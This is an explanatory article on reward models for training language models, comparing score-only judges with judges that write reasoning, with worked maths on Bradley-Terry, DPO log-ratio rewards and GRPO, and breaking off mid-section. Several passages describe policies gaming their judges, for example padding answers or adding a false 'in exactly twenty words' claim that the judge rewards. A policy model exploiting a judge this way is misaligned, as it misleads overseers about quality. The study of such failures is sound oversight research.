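# Explicit reasoning and implicit scoring in reward models: trade-offs for scalable oversight

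## What reward models do and why human judgement runs short

A reward model is a model that judges a language model's outputs so that a person doesn't have to judge each one. Developers use reward models during training, where the judgements steer what the language model learns, and afterwards, to pick the best of several answers. The language model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Some reward models return only a score, while others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Which kind supervises better matters in practice to anyone who trains a language model, and it matters for safety once people can no longer judge the outputs by themselves.

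### How a policy learns from comparisons

The method began as a way to save human time. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for everything the system tries, and a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. A second network learned to predict those preferences, and the system trained on the predictions. People had to comment on less than 1% of what the system did. Comparing is also often easier than grading. Most people can say which of two summaries is better, even if they couldn't justify a particular score for either.

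*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the policy learned to imitate those answers. The labellers then ranked the policy's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings to score preferred outputs higher. Finally, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

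No person labels anything in that last step. The policy learns from the reward model alone, so it can learn the reward model's mistakes. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n sampling is a milder way to use the same scores, because it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

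### A number or a written verdict

Suppose a user asks a policy to explain in no more than twenty words why the sea is salty. The policy replies: "In exactly twenty words: Rain dissolves salts out of rock, rivers carry them down to the sea, and there the water evaporates while the salt stays behind." The explanation is sound, but it is 23 words long, not counting the opening phrase.

A scalar reward model takes in the request and the reply and returns one number, such as 1.7. It is a language model with an added output layer that turns the network's internal state into that number. The score means little except in comparison with the scores of other replies. Nobody can tell from the score whether the three extra words lowered it or the phrase "in exactly twenty words" raised it.

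A reasoning reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. For this reply, it might note the word limit, count 23 words, observe that the claim of twenty is false, and give 4 out of 10. A person who doubts the score can repeat the count. But the reasoning takes computation to produce and doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. The model might miscount, or count correctly and still give the reply 9. It might also have given the 4 for a reason unrelated to the word count, such as the clumsy opening.

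The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts judges into discriminative models, which output only a score, and generative models, which write a critique (text that names strengths or flaws) from which the reward follows. One common design fits neither category well. A developer can ask an ordinary language model whether a reply is good and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. This answer-only judge generates a word but writes no reasons. For oversight, it belongs with the discriminative models because both use implicit scoring, in which whatever reasoning occurs stays inside the network and only a score or verdict comes out.

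### Another meaning of "implicit"

Unfortunately the literature already uses "implicit reward model" for something else. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the human comparisons directly. The trained policy then defines a reward through its own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

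$x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The numerator is the probability the trained policy gives the response, the denominator is the probability a reference model gives it (normally the same policy before this training), and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If training made a response twice as likely, its reward is $\beta \ln 2$, about $0.69\beta$. The reward is zero if the probability didn't change and negative if it fell. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that researchers commonly call this quantity an "implicit reward". "Log-ratio reward" is a safer name, because "implicit" here has nothing to do with whether a judge writes down its reasoning.

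The word "explicit" makes the clash worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare log-ratio rewards with what they call explicit reward models, which are networks with a linear output layer that returns a number. This is the scalar reward model of the salty-sea example, which gives no explanation for its score. So a claim that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones may well compare scalar scores with log-ratio rewards and have no bearing on written reasoning.

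### Good marks on a test, trouble in training

The usual measure of a judge is its static accuracy, which is how often it agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of outputs. With pairs of outputs, this is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the output that the labels prefer. A judge that orders 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 90%, while random guessing would get about 50%. The test takes few resources to run, and researchers can repeat it and use it on more than one judge.

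The outputs in a benchmark are fixed, but in training the reward model scores whatever the current policy writes, and the policy keeps changing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the result as extrapolation, in which the policy moves into regions that the reward model's training data never covered and the reward model must score the outputs there. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is better in every case. The policy then writes ever longer answers, well past the length at which the extra words help.

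Besides drift, another problem is that training selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives credit for the phrase "in exactly twenty words" whether or not it is true. On a fixed test where one pair in two hundred depends on such a false claim, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and nobody would notice. In training, each reply with the phrase gets a slightly higher reward than the same reply without it, so the policy learns to add the phrase everywhere.

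A reward model can also fail in training even if it ranks every output correctly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write. It also proves that a much less accurate model with better-separated scores can then train the policy faster. The proof implies that the best reward model depends on the policy, since scores that separate one policy's outputs well may hardly separate another's.

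Static accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that measures it, treats a good score as necessary but not sufficient for successful preference training. *R-Align* (2026), for example, describes two judges with similar benchmark scores, one of which improved a policy while the other ruined it.

Overoptimisation is training past the point where quality by the true standard starts to fall while the judge's score keeps rising. Gao and his co-authors connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a strict version of the definition, in which raising the proxy reward (the judge's score) lowers the true reward. The strict version is useful because the judge's score may rise faster than quality for a long time while training still improves the model. Training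 does harm only once quality starts to fall, and the judge's score alone does not reveal when that happens.

To see it, someone has to measure quality by a standard other than the judge. Careful human opinion is the obvious choice, but it is expensive, so experimenters often use a gold judge, a stronger model whose verdicts the experiment treats as the truth. The gold judge labels the data, a weaker judge learns from the labels, the policy trains against the weaker judge, and the gold judge then scores the trained policy. Gao and colleagues concede that this setup detects disagreement between the two judges but not any gap between the gold judge and what people want. If a response falsely claims to be "in exactly twenty words" and both judges reward the claim, the experiment records an improvement.

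An outdated reward model can be retrained on new human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 to stop their systems exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, and Ouyang and colleagues note that their reward-model and policy training steps can be repeated indefinitely. But retraining works only as long as people can tell which of two outputs is better.

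### When people can no longer tell

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI outputs that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Its definition has shifted. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues focused on scarce attention, asking how to train AI systems well with limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused on competence. They want labels, reward signals, critiques or other supervision to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance and know things their supervisors don't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise addresses tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Both problems remain, and they arise in practice when outputs are too long, too technical or too numerous.

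The most obvious obstacle to human judgement is the length of what people must review. An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, can produce a log that no one has time to read. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that human evaluation grows more costly as reasoning traces lengthen and interactions take more steps. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, add that agents work between human checkpoints, so a fault can persist across many steps before anyone sees it. If a reward model only gives the log a score of 0.3, the reviewer still has to search all of it for the fault. A written verdict that points to step 412 reduces the reading to about a page, provided that the fault is there and there isn't a worse one elsewhere.

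Extra time doesn't help evaluators much when the output is too technical for them. A person without the mathematics may do no better than guess whether a forty-page proof is correct, even with a free month to study it. Yang and colleagues note that as tasks approach or pass expert difficulty, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors. The same problem affects the reward model's training, because people supplied the labels. If they couldn't distinguish a correct proof from a plausible one, the reward model has learned to reward plausibility. Written reasoning might help by breaking the judgement into steps, some of which a non-expert can follow, but it might equally supply a fluent argument for the wrong verdict.

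There may also be far more outputs than any staff could read, even if each one is short and easy to judge. Reward models of either kind can handle this volume, and implicit scoring takes less compute because the model writes no reasoning. People can still inspect only a sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how human reviewers could keep up with AI systems that produce code and experiments in bulk, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

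A judge meant to help with any of this has to reach correct verdicts, including on the odd outputs that a policy produces during training, and should let people check those verdicts. Bowman and colleagues include both requirements in their account of what a non-expert supervisor needs, which is to get the task done reliably and to have justified confidence that it was. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. For example, a scalar reward model could be right every time and still give its overseers no grounds for confidence beyond its past record.

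In ordinary preference training, the first task is almost all that matters. The policy receives only the final reward, so the judge's written reasons affect the policy only if they change the verdict. But the reasons matter in themselves to an overseer who has to decide whether to trust the judge. The salty-sea example makes checking them look too easy, because anyone can count to 23. With the forty-page proof, the overseer can follow some of the judge's steps and must trust the rest. Even if every step is correct, that doesn't show whether the steps produced the verdict.

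## Scoring without written reasoning

### One pass through the network

A scalar reward model takes in the prompt and response as a single text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's list and can draw on earlier tokens to do so, so after the last layer, the final token's list can reflect the whole prompt and response. Researchers call this list the final hidden state.

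An ordinary language model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. A scalar reward model passes it to a linear layer instead, often called a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the final hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 1.0, and $b$ was zero. A response with the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) would score 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4, and one with (0.5, −1, 0.6) would score 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.6.

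The model can't work through a problem step by step in writing before it scores a reply. A hard reply gets the same 32 layers as an easy one. The model can penalise the salty-sea reply for running to 23 words only if its layers detect the excess length and its head gives that a negative weight.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Nobody tells the model that a reply deserves 1.4, since the labels only record which of two replies a person preferred. The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$:

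$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

With the scores 1.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. If the labeller preferred the first reply, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller preferred the second, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17.

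Training changes the head, and usually the rest of the network too, to lower the average loss. Each pair raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. For a gap of 0.8, that probability is 0.31 if the model ordered the pair correctly and 0.69 if it didn't. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 4 has almost no influence, because the model gives the wrong choice a probability below 2%.

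The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so scores of 101.4 and 100.6 would give the same loss as 1.4 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this objective constrains relative differences and needs no absolute scores. An overseer therefore can't treat 1.4 as a pass mark. Comparisons across prompts are also unreliable, because both replies in a training pair answer the same prompt. A history answer that scores 1.4 isn't necessarily better than a coding answer that scores 0.9.

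The gap between two replies' scores also doesn't show why labellers disagreed. A gap of 0.8 is the best fit if 69 labellers in 100 prefer the first reply. The other 31 might have found the two replies almost equal, or they might have cared strongly about something that the majority ignored.

### Taking a score from an answer-only judge

An answer-only judge keeps the ordinary output layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of "Yes" can serve as the reward. Razin and colleagues describe a training method for such judges that raises the probability of "Yes" after preferred replies and of "No" after rejected ones. A developer can skip this training and ask a language model for a score from 1 to 9.

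The obvious way to read the mark is to take the most likely digit, but this throws information away. Suppose the judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 5. The most likely mark is 7. The expected score weights each possible mark by its probability:

$$\sum_s s \cdot p(s) = 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 6.9$$

For another reply, the judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.4 on 8 and 0.1 on 5. The most likely mark is also 7, so the two replies tie on that measure, but this reply's expected score is 7.2, which separates them.

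Ties of this sort are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both readings on four language models from 2024, using 2,985 labelled pairs from the benchmark RewardBench and 1,132 from the benchmark MT-Bench. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o marked replies one at a time on RewardBench without an explanation, its accuracy was 84% by the most likely mark and 88% by the expected score. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72% and 79%. Llama's most likely marks were tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected score was 69% accurate on those pairs. A finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. When GPT-4o could use marks from 1 to 99, its ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20%.

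Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found, in *JudgeMoE*, that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single decoded mark, and that the best range of marks varied unpredictably across judges and datasets.

The expected score is most useful when the judge hasn't written anything first. Wang and colleagues also asked their judges for a brief explanation before the mark, and this narrowed the spread of probabilities. A judge that has just written that a reply is mediocre puts nearly all its probability on a mediocre mark, so the expected score adds little. For judges that gave marks, the expected score was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. But the smaller judges generally needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two replies directly. A few sentences on request are a weak form of reasoning, so this result may not carry over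 to judges trained to reason at length.

### The log-ratio reward

The log-ratio reward needs neither a new output layer nor a question about quality. It comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift. If a developer trains a policy to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible policy has a known form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out in slightly different notation:

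$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, leaving the log-ratio reward. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the Bradley-Terry loss using this reward.

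With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.8 between two replies means that the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's has grown about 3,000-fold. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so across a 100-token reply, a factor of 3,000 comes to only about 8% per token.

The log-ratio reward is a sum over individual tokens, while the linear head computes its reward from one hidden state that represents the whole reply. The two rewards therefore depend on the wording in different ways.

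### Why rewording hurts the log-ratio reward more

Several research groups had noticed that log-ratio rewards rank unfamiliar replies less accurately than linear heads do. This was odd, because a developer can build both from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same loss. Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by working out how one training step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the reward of some other reply $\bar{y}$. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden states fixed. For a linear head, the change is proportional to

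$$h(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big)$$

The reward of $\bar{y}$ rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred reply's than with the rejected reply's. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, and the words themselves don't appear in the formula, so a paraphrase of a good reply should gain reward along with the original.

For the log-ratio reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar{y}$ with a token in the training replies. Each pairing has a coefficient that is positive if the token in $\bar{y}$ matches the one in the preferred reply, but can be negative if they differ, even where the hidden states are similar. So a training step that raises the reward of "yes" can lower the reward of "certainly".

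Suppose every reply is a single token and training changes only the output layer. That layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on comparisons doesn't change the rows of tokens that don't appear in them. For any two unseen tokens, the difference in log-ratio reward therefore stays at zero, and accuracy is exactly 50% however long training lasts. A linear head doesn't have a separate row for each token, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if their hidden states are arranged well.

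The researchers then tested the prediction on four small language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies expressed agreement in phrases like "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The linear heads and the log-ratio rewards both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On rewordings such as "My response would be certainly", the linear heads were still perfect, but the log-ratio rewards were correct about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed the log-ratio ranking on the new wording.

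That experiment was artificial, and the gap was smaller on realistic data. The researchers trained both kinds of reward on six language models with one to eight billion parameters, using either general chat comparisons or mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three types of test pairs: new pairs from the same source, pairs that posed similar tasks in different words, and pairs from another subject. For the chat-trained models, the reworded pairs were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

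| Training data | Test pairs | Linear head | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio reward generalised worse than the linear head whenever the wording changed, most of all after training on mathematics. But the log-ratio reward did ten points better on new subjects, when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The linear heads also separated good from bad replies by a wider margin relative to the spread of their scores, which should help a policy learn faster.

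Razin and colleagues also ruled out three other explanations. One was the popular idea that a log-ratio reward is harder to learn because the same model must learn to generate good replies as well as recognise them. They prove that the model doesn't have to learn to generate them. A log-ratio reward can rank every correct reply above every incorrect one while the chance of generating a correct reply rises by no more than a fixed factor. For example, multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance by 3,000 still leaves it below one in 300 million. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in large networks. The log-ratio reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, but its underlying model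 generated no valid routes.

The other two candidate explanations for the gap were that a log-ratio reward depends on hidden states from the middle of a reply, where the meaning is still incomplete, and that it subtracts the reference model's log probability. The researchers tested the first by training linear heads on the intermediate hidden states and the second by trying log-ratio rewards without the reference model. The gap remained in both cases.

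Token-level sensitivity is thus a well-supported cause, though the proofs assume fixed hidden states and the experiments only cover models of up to eight billion parameters. The result matters to anyone who wants to reuse a policy as a judge, but neither reward involves written reasoning.

### Finding out what lies behind a score

An overseer who sees only a score of 1.7 for the salty-sea reply has little information about why the model gave that score. One remedy is to have the model return several scores. People rate replies separately for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the model learns to predict each rating, usually by minimising the squared error. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into one reward. ArmoRM, an open reward model built on Llama 3, predicts 19 such scores and varies their weights with the prompt.

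If the salty-sea reply got 4.5 out of 5 for correctness and 2 for following instructions, the overseer would at least know to check how it followed the instructions. But the overseer couldn't tell whether the 2 reflected the word count, the false claim about the word count or something irrelevant. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of multi-attribute models in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and add that the extra ratings cost more to collect and vary more between raters.

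Zhang and colleagues instead build the reward from features inside the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature represents one recognisable idea. They attach it halfway up a Llama 3 model and discard the layers above it. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight, and the model learns the weights from ordinary comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. An overseer can list the features that raised a score, or change one weight without affecting replies in which that feature is inactive. *SAFER* (2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder to identify safety-related features in an existing reward model.

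The arithmetic is exact, but the feature names are GPT-4o's interpretations of passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as covering calculations and programming, after reading passages that included a boxed numerical answer and advice about reusable code. An overseer could conclude from this that the reward model gives extra reward to technical-looking text, but wouldn't know whether it can tell a correct calculation from a wrong one, which matters more for oversight.

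The parts of a network that contribute most to a score are also not necessarily the parts that determine it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Every layer adds something to the final hidden state, and the head is linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. Across about 600 pairs of replies, the last layers dominated these contributions. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred reply with its activity on the rejected reply and measured how far the score moved. The rankings of components by contribution and by this effect did not agree, with an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

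In one Skywork-Reward example, the component with the largest contribution was in the last layer and added 5.6 points to the score. Yet swapping components in the late layers hardly changed the score, while swapping one in the first layer moved it by about 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other routes through the network can compensate for a missing late component, but nothing later can repair a fault at the start.

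The swapping test used only one pair of replies for each of three qualities in each model, so the correlations are rough. They show that a breakdown of contributions can mislead, but not how often it does.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts. In Skywork-Reward, pushing the hidden state towards "confidence" raised the score, and pushing it towards "hedging" raised it by nearly as much. Since these concepts are near opposites, the directions may represent something they share rather than the concepts themselves. None of these methods works on a proprietary reward model unless the overseer has access to its weights.

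### Changing the input

An overseer can learn a good deal about a reward model without interpreting its hidden states, by changing a reply and scoring it again. Suppose the salty-sea reply, which falsely claims to be "in exactly twenty words", scores 1.7 as written, 1.2 without that phrase, and 1.8 with the phrase and a true count of twenty. The phrase then adds 0.5 points, while obeying the word limit adds only 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model gives a 62% chance that a person would prefer the reply with the false claim to the same reply without it.

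For very short replies, researchers can try every possibility. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Models with similar training produced quite different rankings. Several also gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content, since such words often appear in abusive text.

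The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of the differences to the language models the reward models were built on. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, on 27 prompts that asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever. On 27 prompts that asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The language models' word probabilities showed the same split before any preference training, so an overseer who checked every human comparison in the training data would still miss this influence on the scores.

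Findings about scores for single words may not hold for full replies, although the 2025 study extended part of its analysis to longer sequences. The overseer also can't test every possible longer reply, so they must choose what to change. That was easy for the salty-sea reply because the suspicious phrase was obvious. With the forty-page proof, an overseer who can't find the errors doesn't know which lines to edit. It is easier to take a proof that experts have already checked, plant an error in it and see whether the score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the model misses errors of that kind. Even if it falls, the model may still miss mistakes in a new proof that nobody thought to plant.

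## Writing reasons before the verdict

### A chain of text, then a verdict

A reasoning reward model can count the words of the salty-sea reply in its written reasoning, whereas an implicit scorer has to detect the excess within a fixed number of layers. The reasoning model generates each token with a new pass through the network, using all the earlier tokens as input. A 200-token count therefore gives it about 200 passes instead of one, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones.

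Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a chain for short. After writing it, the judge gives a verdict much as an answer-only judge would, for example through the probability of "Yes", but with the chain as part of its input. The judge usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can write different chains about the same reply and reach different verdicts. The overall probability of "Yes" is a sum over every chain the judge might write:

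$$P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y) = \sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $z$ is a chain. Each chain counts in proportion to the probability that the judge writes it. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible chains, but a developer can estimate it by sampling $K$ chains and averaging:

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z_i)$$

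The average needs no weights, since likelier chains turn up more often in the sample. Suppose a developer asks whether the salty-sea reply obeys the twenty-word limit and samples five chains:

| Chain | What the judge writes | Probability of "Yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 23 words | 0.05 |
| 2 | Counts 23 words, wonders whether "in exactly twenty words" is a joke | 0.10 |
| 3 | Miscounts and gets 20 | 0.90 |
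| 4 | Counts 23 words and notes the false claim | 0.05 |
| 5 | Miscounts and gets 22 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.25. A developer who sampled only chain 3 would have used 0.90 and rewarded the reply. With five chains that vary this much, the estimate is typically off by about 0.16, and 32 chains would bring that down to about 0.06.

Averaging over several chains also restores the uncertainty that is lost once a judge has written its reasons, since other chains may disagree. But it reduces only the error from random sampling. If in every chain the judge accepts the phrase "in exactly twenty words" without checking it, averaging a thousand chains won't correct the mistake. Averaging repeated scores from a scalar reward model has no effect, because the model returns the same number each time.

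### How it began in 2024

Developers could already prompt an ordinary language model to give reasons before judging. Between August and October 2024, three groups published ways to train a reward model to do this.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers, which are reward models that judge whether a solution is correct. The verifier learned by imitating written checks of mathematics solutions. Having people write these checks is expensive, so they had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, write them for grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and kept only those with the right verdict. This filter is weak on its own, because a careless check with a yes-or-no verdict passes half the time by luck. So while Gemini wrote each check, they also showed it a solution that reached the correct answer. The verifier never saw that solution, and it performed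 much better when trained on checks written this way.

In one test problem, two streaming services cost \$10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution missed the word "each" and charged \$8 for the pair instead of \$16. A verifier that returned only a score gave the solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The reasoning verifier recalculated the price and gave an average probability of 0.0015 over 32 chains. Its average was less decisive for a solution with an algebra slip. It gave that solution 0.438, just below 0.5, so it correctly rated the solution as more likely wrong than right, while the score-only verifier gave it 0.827.

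When the reasoning verifier chose among several candidate solutions, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Part of such a gain comes from using any verifier, even one that only gives a score. On abstract algebra questions, for instance, Gemini solved 37.9% without a verifier, 50.0% with the score-only verifier and 53.5% with the reasoning verifier, though neither verifier had trained on anything harder than grade-school problems.

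Zachary Ankner and colleagues introduced CLoud, short for "critique out loud", in the same month. It keeps the linear head of a scalar reward model. The model writes a critique of the reply, and the head then computes a score from the reply and critique together. The model learned by imitating critiques from a more capable model, and Zhang and colleagues object that nobody filtered those critiques for correctness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt CLoud on a 27-billion-parameter model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Sampling eight critiques instead of one raised its average benchmark result only from 68.5 to 68.8. The critiques varied a lot between samples, but the scores hardly changed. Either the critique had little effect on the head's score, or the critiques differed in wording but not in their judgment of the reply.

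In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a judge without a stronger model or a reference solution. They adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B compared pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons, and gave its reasons. The researchers then trained it on the responses whose verdicts matched the dataset's labels. Accuracy on new pairs from the same source barely changed, from 67.8% before training to 67.4% after.

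They then trained on the failures too, pairing chains that led to the wrong verdict with chains that led to the right one and applying direct preference optimisation so that the judge would favour the successful chains. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, level with a scalar reward model trained on the same data. On RewardBench, which none of the judges had trained on, the reasoning judge reached 81.9%, an answer-only judge with the same training data reached 78.9%, and the untrained model reached 77.8%. For judges that wrote reasons, these figures use the majority verdict of 32 samples.

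The gap between the judges on unfamiliar material was wider after training on mathematics, code and logic. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the scalar and answer-only judges scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning judge scored 87.2% and the answer-only judge 70.8%, while the scalar judge did worse than guessing.

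### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Many later systems begin by training the judge through imitation. A stronger model writes chains of reasoning and verdicts for labelled replies, and the judge learns to predict them token by token, as in ordinary language-model training. The judge learns the format and some useful habits, such as counting words before commenting on style.

Mahan and colleagues found that training a judge only to imitate another model's reasoning can make it less accurate. Llama scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback after training entirely on chains written by GPT-4, which is worse than with no training. When GPT-4 supplied chains for the first round only and Llama wrote its own for the next two, accuracy reached 71.7%. Similarly, a judge trained on chains whose writer knew the correct verdict in advance did well on new UltraFeedback pairs but fell below the untrained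 model on RewardBench. They tentatively suggest that the judge had learned to follow chains it wouldn't write itself, so its training hadn't prepared it for the different chains it wrote on an unfamiliar task.

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the judge learns from reasoning chains it has just written. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The "policy" is the model being trained, which here is the judge.

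For each labelled example, the judge writes a group of $G$ chains with verdicts. A simple rule gives chain $i$ a reward $R_i$, commonly +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO then measures each reward against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes a chain more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose six of eight chains reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct chain has an advantage of about 0.58 and each incorrect chain about −1.73. If only two of the eight were right, the advantages would be about 1.73 for the correct chains and −0.58 for the others. So training has a stronger effect on each chain with the rarer outcome. If the eight verdicts are all right or all wrong, the rewards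 are equal and the judge learns nothing from the example.

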